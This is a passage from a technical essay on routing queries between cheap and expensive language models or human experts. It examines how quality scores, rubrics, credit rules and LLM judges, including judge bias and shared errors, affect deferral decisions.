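Ding and colleagues choose the cutoff that sends the most queries to the small model while BARTScore drops by less than 1% on 500 validation queries. With the margin in the labels, this rule sent 96% of test queries to the small model for the two Llama-2 models, 16% for the middle pair and 5% for the pair that was furthest apart. The 1% limit therefore has a large effect on spending, but a 1% drop in BARTScore has no fixed meaning.

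If the large model averages −2.0, a 1% drop relative to the size of that score allows a loss of 0.02. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the gaps and rankings the same, but the large model then averages 8.0, and a 1% drop allows a loss of 0.08, four times as much. Neither percentage is more correct, because zero doesn't represent a worthless answer on either scale.

Some comparisons do not depend on where the scale's zero is. A drop of zero is zero on any scale. In the last row of the table, the margin reduced the drop by about a quarter wherever the zero is, because both percentages are relative to the same baseline. But a 1% drop from GPT-3.5-turbo and a 1% drop from Llama-2 can be different losses in quality.

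Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, note that a target such as "95% of the frontier model's quality" requires a score with a stable zero and equal intervals. They add that such a target can mislead even when the score is accuracy, which has a real zero. If the best model is right 99% of the time, keeping 95% of its quality permits 94.05% accuracy, so errors rise from 1% to 5.95%, almost sixfold. A limit on the percentage points lost would make this increase visible.

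### A pass bar for each task

In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) serve six business tasks with four models, the most expensive of which, GPT-4-Turbo, costs about 800 times as much as the cheapest. They run every training query on every model and turn the scores into pass/fail labels by setting a minimum passing score for each task. The router learns to choose the cheapest model that passes, and when an answer is uncertain, a cascade sends the query to the next model up.

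The bars follow companies' service agreements. A reply to a customer needs a BERTScore of at least 0.65 and a financial summary needs a ROUGE-L of 0.42. The other four tasks have more definite answers, with bars of 0.88 to 0.92 in F1 for extraction and classification and 0.82 in accuracy for legal risk. Guo and colleagues then moved all the bars together:

| Change in the bars | Quality, relative to GPT-4-Turbo | Cost, relative to GPT-4-Turbo | Queries sent to GPT-4-Turbo |
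|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 95.9% | 11.3% | 2% |
| −5% | 96.5% | 13.2% | 3% |
| None | 97.1% | 15.9% | 5% |
| +5% | 97.8% | 21.8% | 9% |
| +10% | 98.4% | 31.2% | 14% |

Raising the bars by 10% almost doubles the cost and adds 1.3 points of measured quality. A full 10% rise would put the bar for classifying customers' requests above 1, the highest possible F1, so the last row can't be a full 10% rise on every task. The system saves at least 69% at every setting, which is why the paper presents these results as robust. But the choice of bar still matters, because the most expensive model gets seven times as many queries at the top of the range as at the bottom.

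Guo and colleagues conclude that BERTScore exaggerates differences in quality but ranks the models correctly. Three experts rated 200 customer replies and 200 summaries on a five-point scale and compared each with GPT-4-Turbo's version:

| | Automatic score, GPT-4-Turbo → routed | Human rating, GPT-4-Turbo → routed | Routed answer better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer replies | BERTScore 72.4 → 69.7 | 4.3 → 4.1 | 8% / 65% / 27% |
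| Summaries | ROUGE-L 48.7 → 46.9 | 4.2 → 4.0 | 11% / 65% / 24% |

These numbers don't establish that BERTScore exaggerates the loss. For customer replies, it fell by 3.7%, while the human rating fell by 4.7%. These percentages also depend on each scale's arbitrary zero, so a better test would compare each loss with the gap between two fixed models. Always using the second-cheapest model gives a BERTScore of 61.8, which is 10.6 points below GPT-4-Turbo. The routed replies lost 2.7 points, or about 25% of that gap. The same calculation isn't possible for the human ratings because the experts didn't rate the cheaper model's replies.

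The direction of the router's mistakes is better evidence. Its decisions agreed with human judgment 84–87% of the time, and most of the disagreements were unnecessary escalations, as one would expect if the metric marked some acceptable answers as failures. Still, about 8–9% of the routed answers were substantially worse than GPT-4-Turbo's, which the average ratings of 4.1 and 4.3 don't show.

The arbitrary zero also affects the paper's main quality figure. The routed replies reached 96.3% of GPT-4-Turbo's BERTScore but only 75% of its improvement over the second-cheapest model.

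### Routing translations by expected improvement

A pass threshold shows whether an answer is good enough, but a team with a fixed budget needs to know where the expert would help most. *RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a router to predict this directly for translation. A model with 0.6 billion parameters translates most sentences, and the expert, a model with 8 billion, translates a fixed share. The translations are between English and Chinese and between English and Russian, in both directions. XCOMET-XXL, a model that compares translations with a human reference, rates their quality, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

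The router predicts the gain before the small model has written anything. It takes the small model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and passes it through a single linear layer, which Luo and colleagues train to minimize the squared error in the predicted gain. With 30% of sentences going to the large model, the average improvement on those sentences was:

| How the system chose the 30% | Average improvement |
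|---|---|
| Largest true gains | 19.48 |
| Lowest true quality from the small model | 16.73 |
| Largest predicted gains (RouteLMT) | 12.13 |
| Lowest predicted quality from the small model | 11.77 |
| Longest sentences | 9.35 |
| At random | 5.83 |

The first two rows show that translation quality is the wrong quantity to route on. Even with perfect knowledge, sending the worst translations to the large model loses 14% of the possible improvement, because some sentences are hard for both models. Among the trained routers the difference is much smaller, at 0.36 points per routed sentence. On colloquial text, the router that predicted quality did slightly better, scoring 8.92 against 8.87. Prediction errors seem to matter more at this stage than the choice of target.

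Deferral also made some translations worse. About 8% of the sentences sent to the large model lost at least 5 points. Luo and colleagues tried checking the small model's draft before deferring, which reduced this to 5.7% and raised the average improvement to 16.73. This matches the result for a system that knows the draft's true quality, so the check probably used the human reference, which a live translation service wouldn't have.

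Two examples from Luo and colleagues show how a reference-based score can give errors the wrong weight. For a Chinese sentence whose reference is "I can say whatever I want," the large model wrote "I like to speak my mind" and scored 36 points lower than the small model, which translated the sentence literally. They argue that the large model changed the meaning as well as the wording. In a headline about "WA's jails", the large model wrongly expanded "WA" to "Western Australia" and scored only 10 points lower than the small model, which kept the abbreviation, though a reader would probably mind the wrong place more than the loose translation.

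### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the reference answer with a list of weighted criteria, so two different replies can both get full marks. In the dead laptop example, testing the charger and booking a repair both meet the criterion "gives the customer a safe next step". *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research assistants on everyday questions, applies this principle to recommendations. Its criteria check whether an answer satisfies the user's constraints, and criteria about specific examples are optional unless the question asks for them.

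The basic score is the share of available points that an answer earns:

s = Σ w_i·c_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the weight of criterion i and c_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, uses this formula when all the weights are positive. In one set of research questions that it covers, the weights run from 1 for a nice detail to 3 for a core finding.

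*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a large example from law and finance. It has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, and 182 professionals contributed to it. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10. Criteria with negative weights describe things a good answer avoids, such as discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply. Other experts reviewed the finished rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the judgments about whether criteria were valid. A language model checks each answer against the criteria.

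When a rubric has negative criteria, the usual score is the sum of all points, positive and negative, divided by the sum of the positive weights, so an answer can score below zero. Akyürek and colleagues clip their reported averages to between 0 and 1, which is harmless for a leaderboard, but a deferral system shouldn't clip each answer. If a harmful draft scores −0.3 and the expert's answer scores 0.6, deferring gains 0.9. Clipping the draft's score to zero reduces that gain to 0.6, which understates the benefit of deferring on the most harmful drafts.

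An empty answer also earns credit when a rubric states a prohibition as a positive criterion, such as "avoids confirming a figure that the workbook contradicts". *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional spreadsheets, marks such criteria with fixed phrases because they determine how much credit an empty answer gets. If the prohibition instead carries a negative weight, as in PRBench, an empty answer gets no credit for complying with it.

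The weights in PRBench also conflict with its definitions. It defines a "critically important" criterion, worth 8 to 10 points, as one without which an answer fails to address the question adequately. A "critically detrimental" error, worth −8 to −10, makes an answer fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical. But the score is based on the sum of the points. If a rubric has one critical criterion worth 10 points and fifteen others worth 5 each, for a total of 85, an answer that misses only the critical one scores 75/85 = 0.88. If it also makes a critically detrimental error worth −10, it still scores 0.76.

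Longer rubrics make this worse. *FinProBench* (2026), a test of financial assistants, has a median of 43 criteria with weights of up to 5, and gives catastrophic failures negative weights. If 40 of those criteria are positive and average 2 points each, subtracting 5 for a catastrophe lowers the score by only 0.06.

Good rubrics also take a lot of expert time. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a finding that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the accuracy of automatic grading by about 27%. It also reports that one medical benchmark needed 262 physicians. *FinProBench* reduced the time to write a rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes by reusing 60–70% of the criteria across tasks in the same job. Even at that rate, rubrics for 1,000 training queries would take almost 600 hours. A shop whose technicians can answer a query in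 a few minutes could not write a new rubric for each query, so it would need criteria that apply to groups of queries.

### Three ways of giving credit

Once an answer has a rubric score s, someone still has to decide what that score is worth. There are three common rules:

- **Linear credit** is s itself.
- **A pass bar** gives 1 if s is at least b and 0 otherwise.
- **Gated credit** is s if the answer meets every essential criterion. Otherwise it can't exceed a cap, which may be zero.

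Suppose a reply about the laptop is graded on five equally weighted criteria. It should explain how to force a restart, how to test the charger, how to book a repair and what the warranty covers, and it should warn against charging a swollen battery. The model's draft meets four of the criteria, and the technician's reply would meet all five. A fully satisfactory reply is worth $15, the technician costs $4, and the shop has already paid for the draft.

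| Credit rule | Credit for draft | Credit for technician | Value of deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.8 | 1 | $3 | Send draft |
| Pass bar at five of five | 0 | 1 | $15 | Defer |
| Pass bar at four of five | 1 | 1 | $0 | Send draft |
| Gated, warranty missing | 0.8 | 1 | $3 | Send draft |
| Gated at zero, battery warning missing | 0 | 1 | $15 | Defer |

The draft is the same distance from perfect in every row. With linear credit, the shop defers it only if a satisfactory reply is worth more than $20, because 20% of that value has to exceed $4. With a bar at five of five, the shop defers it whenever a satisfactory reply is worth more than $4. If the reply is worth between $4 and $20, the shop therefore sends the draft to the technician under the bar but keeps it under linear credit.

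When the draft is weak, linear credit can favor deferral where a pass bar does not. If the draft meets one criterion and the technician would meet three, linear credit values the improvement at $6 and the shop defers. If passing requires four of five criteria, both replies fail and the technician's work adds no value. Under a pass bar, experts therefore spend their time on answers they can get to pass, even if they would improve other answers more.

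A team that uses a passing threshold has to apply it to each answer before averaging. If half the drafts for a certain kind of query meet three of five criteria and half meet all five, the average score is 0.8. That meets a threshold of four out of five, even though half the drafts fail. The right credit for this kind of query is 0.5, the fraction of drafts that pass.

### When part of an answer is worth nothing

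Linear credit makes sense when each part of an answer is useful by itself. A customer who learns how to test the charger benefits even if the reply omits the warranty. Linear credit also limits the effect of grading mistakes. Misjudging one of five criteria changes the value of the laptop reply by $3. With a pass bar, the same mistake changes the value by $15 if it moves the reply across the bar, and otherwise has no effect.

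The objection to linear credit is that a contract clause that meets 80% of its requirements may be worth nothing. A clause meant to limit a supplier's liability doesn't give the supplier the protection it needs if it omits the amount of the limit, even if the rest is well drafted. Many spreadsheet questions are similar. In *GDP.xlsx*, 39 of the 70 rubrics require every item in a set and forbid any others, because a list of overdue invoices with one missing could lead to a wrong payment. For work like this, requiring full marks to pass reflects an answer's value more accurately than linear credit does.

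The bar for credit can be a comparison with human work instead of a fixed number of points. Studies based on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, give credit when graders judge the model's work to be at least as good as a professional's.

Elbakoury and colleagues describe a softer version, with a penalty that grows with the shortfall:

loss = cost + γ · max(0, q_min − q)

where q_min is the minimum quality and γ is the price of each unit of shortfall. There is no reward for exceeding the minimum, but a near-miss costs little. In their example, a cheap model costs $0.0006 and scores 0.949, an expensive one costs $0.015 and scores 0.950, and the minimum is 0.950. At γ = $2, the cheap answer's loss is $0.0026, so the system keeps it. They recommend a hard requirement wherever meeting the minimum is mandatory.

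Gated credit separates omissions that make an answer useless from those that make it slightly worse. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, grades failures by severity, from critical ones that make the work "essentially invalid or unusable" to minor ones that leave the main result intact. A gate would give an answer with a critical failure little or no credit, however many minor criteria it met. PRBench's severity levels could be used the same way, with a gate on the criteria worth 8 points or more.

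Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *HyDRA*, apply a related idea to choosing between models for GitHub's coding assistant. Their router predicts how much reasoning, code writing, debugging and tool use a query requires. For each model, it adds up the weighted shortfalls on these four skills, and extra ability in one skill can't make up for a shortfall in another. The router sends the query to the cheapest model whose total is small enough.

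Their training labels also show a risk of ignoring the cheap model's surpluses. The label for each skill is the strong model's advantage over the cheap one, with negative values set to zero. If the strong model is one point better on half of a group of queries and one point worse on the other half, its average gain is zero, but the labels average 0.5. A router trained on them would choose the strong model too often. It is safer to apply a gate to each answer's credit and keep the difference between the two credits, even when it is negative.

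A gate's effect depends heavily on who decides what is essential. If the shop forgets to mark the battery warning as essential, the dangerous draft gets 0.8 and goes to the customer. If it marks everything as essential, only drafts with full marks pass, and technicians spend their time adding warranty details. What counts as essential also depends on what happens to the answer next. A client who signs the incomplete liability clause has no protection, but a lawyer who is going to revise it anyway may need only a minute to fill in the amount.

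## Judge models as the source of the score

Even with a reference or rubric, someone still has to read each answer and decide how good it is. A judge model is a language model that researchers prompt to do this. It can grade thousands of answers cheaply, so researchers often train routers on its scores. Any mistakes in those scores carry over into the deferral rule.

### Grading one answer or comparing two

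In single-answer grading, the prompt contains the query, one answer and a scale that describes each level. The judge usually writes a short justification and then a number. In *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026), a router that keeps average spending under a limit, the judge gives each answer three scores between 0 and 1. The final score weights reasoning at 0.4, instruction following at 0.3 and clear communication at 0.3.

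These weights give a lot of credit for polish. Suppose the draft for the customer with the dead laptop politely recommends the wrong repair, and the judge gives it 0.2 for reasoning and 0.9 for each of the other two criteria. Its score is 0.62. A technician's correct but curt reply might get 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, for a score of 0.79. If a full unit of quality is worth $20, the gain of 0.17 is worth $3.40. That is less than the technician's $4 cost, so the shop would send the wrong advice.

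In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same query and outputs "A", "B" or "tie". Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so careful evaluators run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval also uses pairwise comparisons.

A comparison shows which answer is better but not by how much. An answerer can therefore win most comparisons and still be worse on average, as can also happen with the soft labels that Ding and colleagues used.

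The number of pairwise comparisons also grows faster than the number of answerers. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) graded answers one at a time partly for this reason in *MultiTurnRoute*, a system that chooses a model for each turn of a conversation. Their five models need five grades per turn, but comparing every pair would take ten comparisons. This objection doesn't apply with one model and one expert, because there is only one pair.

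Either procedure can include a reference answer. The judge then checks whether an answer has the same meaning as the reference. This helps when the judge lacks knowledge of the subject, and it avoids ROUGE's problem with synonyms. But the reference can't be the technician's own reply, for the reason given earlier. Without a reference, the judge relies on its own knowledge and tends to accept mistakes it would make itself.

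Ties are much more common in single-answer grading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. The two scores were equal in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers. When the same judge compared the answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of cases. A tie makes the measured gain zero, which never covers a fee. If a shop labels each training query "defer" or "keep" from a single pair of scores, a coarse judge will therefore cause many queries to be labelled "keep".

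### How judge errors shrink the gain

Suppose the judge only passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, and its specificity, f, is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. If a share q of someone's answers are acceptable, the share that the judge passes is

q′ = s·q + (1 − f)(1 − q) = (1 − f) + (s + f − 1)·q

If s and f are the same for the model and the expert, the 1 − f cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

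q′_e − q′_m = (s + f − 1)(q_e − q_m)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.8, the factor is 0.7, so a true gain of 0.30 is measured as 0.21. Suppose a full unit of quality is worth $20 and each deferral costs $5, or 0.25 on the quality scale. The shop should defer, because it would get $6 of quality for $5. But the measured gain is worth only $4.20, so the shop does not defer.

If the factor is 0.7 for every kind of query, dividing the measured gain by 0.7 gives the true gain. But if the judge is more accurate on billing questions than on technical ones, the factor differs between the two and no single correction works for both, as with the grader who used only the top half of the scale on technical questions.

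Data from *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* make it possible to test the formula. The study's researchers graded multiple-choice answers in two ways, by comparing the chosen letter with the right one and by asking a judge. The judge was a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, which gave 2 points for a correct and complete answer, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 otherwise. The questions came from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and MedQA, which covers medicine. The table shows the percentage of answers with the right letter and the percentage that got 2 points from the judge:

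| Gemma 4 model | MMLU, right letter | MMLU, judge | MedQA, right letter | MedQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 53.2 | 42.4 | 42.9 | 38.1 |
| 4 billion | 62.1 | 47.3 | 59.0 | 50.8 |
| 26 billion | 77.0 | 54.5 | 78.4 | 84.4 |
| 31 billion | 82.1 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 88.8 |
| Gain from smallest to largest | 28.9 | 15.9 | 40.4 | 50.7 |

On MMLU, one pair of error rates fits all four models. Results for the smallest and largest models imply that the judge passes about 68% of answers with the right letter and 13% of those with the wrong one. These rates predict that it passes 47.3% and 55.5% of answers from the two models in between, and it actually passes 47.3% and 54.5%. The difference between the two rates, s + f − 1, is 0.55, so the judge's scores miss almost half of the gain from using the largest model. If deferring cost 0.20, an operator relying on the judge's scores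 would keep MMLU questions on the smallest model, even though the letters would justify deferring them.

The same explanation can't hold for MedQA. Since s and f are at most 1, a judge that makes the same errors on every model can only shrink the gain, but here the gain rose from 40.4 points with letter scoring to 50.7 with the judge. At a deferral cost of 0.45, the judge's scores would justify sending medical questions to the largest model, but the letter scores would not.

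### When the judge favors one answerer

The study attributes the MedQA result to style. The two larger models wrote confident, well-organized medical prose, and the judge often gave it full marks even when the answer letter was wrong. The judge has the same weights as the 26-billion-parameter model and might have favored that model's answers, but it overrated the 31-billion-parameter model by almost as much (5.5 points, against 5.9 for the smaller model).

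Other explanations account for at most part of the difference. The letter check left out answers in which it found no letter, but counting these as wrong would raise the MedQA gain only to 42.1 points. A length limit also cut off 57% of the MedQA answers. If the smaller models' answers were affected more, the judge may have given them lower scores for being unfinished.

To see what favoritism does to deferral, suppose the judge passes an extra share d of the model's unacceptable answers because they read well, and rejects an extra share k of the expert's acceptable answers because they don't. Its specificity is then f − d for the model, its sensitivity is s − k for the expert, and the measured gain becomes

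(s + f − 1)(q_e − q_m) − d(1 − q_m) − k·q_e

The second term is largest when the model is usually wrong, and the third is largest when the expert is usually right. The judge therefore understates the gain most on the queries where deferral helps most. Here is the effect when 60% of the model's answers and 90% of the expert's are acceptable:

| Judge | Model's measured score | Expert's measured score | Measured gain | Value at $20 |
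|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | $6.00 |
| s = 0.9 and f = 0.8 for both | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.21 | $4.20 |
| Also passes more of the model's bad answers (d = 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.13 | $2.60 |
| Also rejects more of the expert's good answers (k = 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 | $0.80 |

Dividing by 0.7 no longer recovers the true gain. Even if the model and the expert were equally good, the expert would seem worse.

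This is a bigger risk when the expert is a person. Two language models often write similarly, so a judge that gives higher scores for headings, full sentences and a friendly opening raises both models' scores. A technician who types "Hold power 30 sec, then call us" gets none of that benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favor longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. Both biases would usually help the model against the technician.

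One of their tests shows how hard it is to detect such a bias. LFQA is a set of human-rated answers, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on who wrote each answer matched the human ratings 68.1% of the time. The judges, which read the answers, matched them 65.0% to 71.7% of the time, and none differed significantly from the rule. A judge could match the ratings this well just by recognizing ChatGPT's style. The test doesn't show whether the judges did this, so a shop should measure agreement with human ratings separately for technicians' replies and for the model's drafts.

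### Agreement across queries and within a query

Landesberg's main experiment shows why it isn't enough to check a judge the usual way, by correlating its scores with trusted ones across a large set of answers. The experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, with four answers to each prompt from Llama models of similar strength. GPT-5 graded every answer. An earlier evaluation pipeline had already given each answer the trusted score, a number between 0 and 1.

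The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many teams would accept. Landesberg then sent the answer with the highest judge score for each prompt, as a system does when it samples several answers and delivers the best one (this is called best-of-N selection), and measured

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

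The judge recovered only 21.0% of the possible improvement. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones, and the judge's scores often reflect this. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the trusted scores and 74% in the judge's scores. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was 0.27. Deferral depends on the remaining differences between answers to the same prompt, because the prompt's average cancels out of q_e − q_m.

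Landesberg also measured how much a difference between two answers to the same prompt shrinks on the judge's scale. The factor was 0.18, and it plays the same role as s + f − 1. A true gain of 0.30 would look like 0.054 on average, so an improvement worth $6 would seem worth $1.08. Averaging over many similar queries removes random errors in the judge's scores, but not this shrinkage. The true factor may be higher than 0.18 because noise in the trusted scores, which Landesberg calls proxies for true quality, also lowers the estimate.

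Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The choice of judge makes a large difference, and the within-prompt correlation is the better guide. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 rank in opposite orders on the two correlations, though their recovery rates are close.

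The choice of test answers also affects how good a judge appears. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to every prompt in the main experiment, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. A shop that tested its judge on technicians' replies and obviously broken drafts would overestimate it in the same way, because the difficult decisions involve drafts that look fine.

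On the 7,000 pairs, direct comparison did much better than separate scores, raising recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 very easy pairs inflate both figures. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores were tied although the trusted scores differed. When comparing directly, the judge chose a side in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for answers that were close to 94.1% for answers that were far apart. So the judge could often detect a difference that didn't show up in its numerical scores. With four answers and a strict limit on tokens, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer. Deferral to one expert involves only one pair, so it is closer to the test on pairs, where comparison worked.

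### Whether judges agree on the best model

If judges often disagree about the best model for a query, a router trained on one judge's scores may learn preferences specific to that judge. Taberner-Miller trained ParetoBandit on scores from DeepSeek-R1 and then had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the same answers to 2,000 prompts. The answers came from Gemini-2.5-Pro, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-8B. All three judges gave Gemini the highest average and Llama the lowest. On individual prompts, however, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with R1 about the best model only 51.3% of the time and Claude only 47.9%, compared with the 33% expected from random picks.

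Taberner-Miller argues that this does little harm because the disagreements are concentrated on prompts where all the models are nearly tied. The supporting data group the prompts by the gap between the models' scores from R1:

| Gap between models | Prompts | Agreement on full ranking (Kendall's W) | GPT-4.1-mini agrees on best model | Claude agrees on best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 603 | 0.17 | 57.5% | 48.3% |
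| 0.05 to 0.10 | 367 | 0.29 | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 294 | 0.43 | 44.9% | 39.5% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 184 | 0.57 | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| 0.30 and over | 552 | 0.71 | 56.3% | 58.0% |

Kendall's W is 0 when the judges' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It rises steadily with the gap, as it must for the argument to hold. But a router has to choose one model, and agreement about the best model doesn't rise steadily. For GPT-4.1-mini, this agreement is slightly lower at the widest gap than at the narrowest. For Claude, it dips at intermediate gaps but is about ten points higher at the widest gap than at the narrowest.

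This is probably because a wide gap often means Llama did badly. All three judges then rank Llama last, which raises W, but they still disagree about whether Gemini or Mistral did better. Those disagreements would matter little if Gemini and Mistral were close, so the table doesn't show how much they matter.

Taberner-Miller separately measured how much the score drops when models are chosen with one judge and the choices are scored with another. By R1's scores, picking the model R1 rates highest for each prompt earns 0.966, the best possible score. Picking the model GPT-4.1-mini or Claude rates highest earns 0.926. Across all pairs of different judges, the choices earn between 95.8% and 97.5% of the best possible score. Always using Gemini earns 0.935 by R1's scores, or 96.8% of the best possible. In all six combinations of different judges, picking a model for each prompt did worse than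 always using Gemini.

It may still make sense to route some prompts to the other two models because Gemini costs about 28 times as much per request as Mistral. But these results give little support to the idea that each prompt has its own best model, since the apparent improvement disappears under a different judge. Tied scores may explain some of this, if ties were broken arbitrarily. For training, it is safer to estimate average gains over groups of similar prompts than to treat the model one judge scores highest as the right answer.

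Taberner-Miller's router does learn averages. It lost 52% to 61% less quality than random routing, measured against ideal choices, depending on the judge. In each run, the training and test scores came from the same judge.

### Errors that judges share

Using several judges would help if they made different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 5,003 human-labeled decisions about whether, or how well, an answer met a criterion. They compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider). A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

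The expensive judges often made the same errors as the cheap ones. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Judges also agreed more with each other than with the human labels on all seven sets of answers that people had mostly rated on a scale.

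The human labels may explain part of this. Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people on six of those seven sets, which could happen if the human raters followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria. Scoring both answerers too low by the same amount would not change the gain, but mistakes about particular answers don't cancel out in this way.

Because the judges share errors, little can be gained from a cascade, in which a cheap judge grades everything and passes uncertain cases to an expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch's cascades saved money but beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the best possible thresholds, chosen using the labels. When the second judge was one of the vendors' more expensive models, the largest gain was 1.7 points.

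Averaging the scores of several judges has the same weakness. If each judge's error in the gain has standard deviation σ and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average over n judges has an error with standard deviation

σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each judge's error has standard deviation σ, averaging the scores of three judges with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.58σ. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ = 0.7, averaging three judges reduces it only to 0.89σ, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.85σ. Averaging does not reduce a preference for polished prose that all the judges share.

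### Correcting the scores

The most direct remedy is to have people grade a sample of answers and compare their grades with the judge's. Suppose the sample contains 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers, and the judge has an estimated s = 0.9 and f = 0.8. The factor s + f − 1 is 0.70, give or take 0.10 at 95% confidence. A measured gain of 0.21, if it comes from many queries, implies a true gain between 0.26 and 0.35, which justifies a cost of 0.25. With only 25 answers of each kind, the range would be 0.23 to 0.42, and the shop couldn't be sure that the gain exceeded the cost.

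The shop needs to measure the judge's error rates separately on the model's replies and the technician's, or it will miss any favoritism. Unacceptable replies from a good technician are rare. If 95% are acceptable, finding 100 bad ones means grading about 2,000. But because bad replies are so rare, an error of 0.2 in the shop's estimate of the judge's error rate on them would move the technician's corrected score by only about 0.01. The graders shouldn't know who wrote each reply, since people can favor a style too.

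The sample also has to contain pairs of answers to the same query. Xue and colleagues chose their judge carefully by most standards, collecting 1,500 human ratings of 500 answers and testing four judges. They picked DeepSeek-V3.1, whose scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings, but this correlation is across answers to different queries. The same kind of correlation reached 0.82 in Landesberg's experiment when the set deliberately included bad answers.

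Rescaling the judge's scores to fit human ratings better doesn't improve recovery either, because a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't break ties or reverse a wrong order. When Landesberg tested such corrections, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. These corrections can still make the size of the average gain more accurate, which matters when the shop compares the gain with a fee. A separate correction for each answerer can also change which one scores higher.

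A cascade can also use labeled data to choose the score below which a draft goes to the expert. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, tested such cutoffs on models that decide whether a case needs an expensive check. Li set each cutoff to miss 5% of the cases needing the check in one half of the data, then measured the miss rate in the other half. Across 500 random splits, the median miss rate stayed near 5%, but about half of the splits exceeded 5%. On tasks with 100 to 200 cases needing the check, the worst twentieth of the splits missed at least 10% to 17% of them. With 800 such cases, the figure was 6% to 8%. Anyone who promises to catch 95% of bad drafts therefore needs several hundred labeled bad drafts or a stricter cutoff.

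Another remedy is to train the router with one judge and test it with another. Xue and colleagues did this with judges from different companies, retraining every router on the new scores. The table gives the area under the curve of quality against cost:

| Training judge | Test judge | New router | Earlier router that reads the whole conversation | Earlier router that reads only the latest query |
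|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.664 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.737 | 0.704 | 0.676 |

The routers stayed in the same order with the new judges, so the new router's lead doesn't come from using the same judge for training and testing. Its lead over its closest rival fell from 0.04 to 0.026 and 0.033, though the new judges may just have spread the scores differently. Testing with a different judge can show that a router has learned one judge's quirks, but it can't show that both judges overrate the same answers. A judge that overrates every model equally can leave the routers in the same order and still make a human expert seem not worth the fee.

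In Li's study, an outside judge reviewed cases on which two decision models disagreed. The judge agreed with Jev, one of the two models, in 131 of the 145 cases it decided. Li did not count this as independent confirmation, because the judge and Jev may have the same preferences.

Exact-match checks don't depend on any model's judgment. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* recommends running them alongside the judge wherever correct answers exist, and building training labels from whichever measure better fits the system's purpose. A shop can check order numbers, prices and opening hours this way, even in a longer reply.

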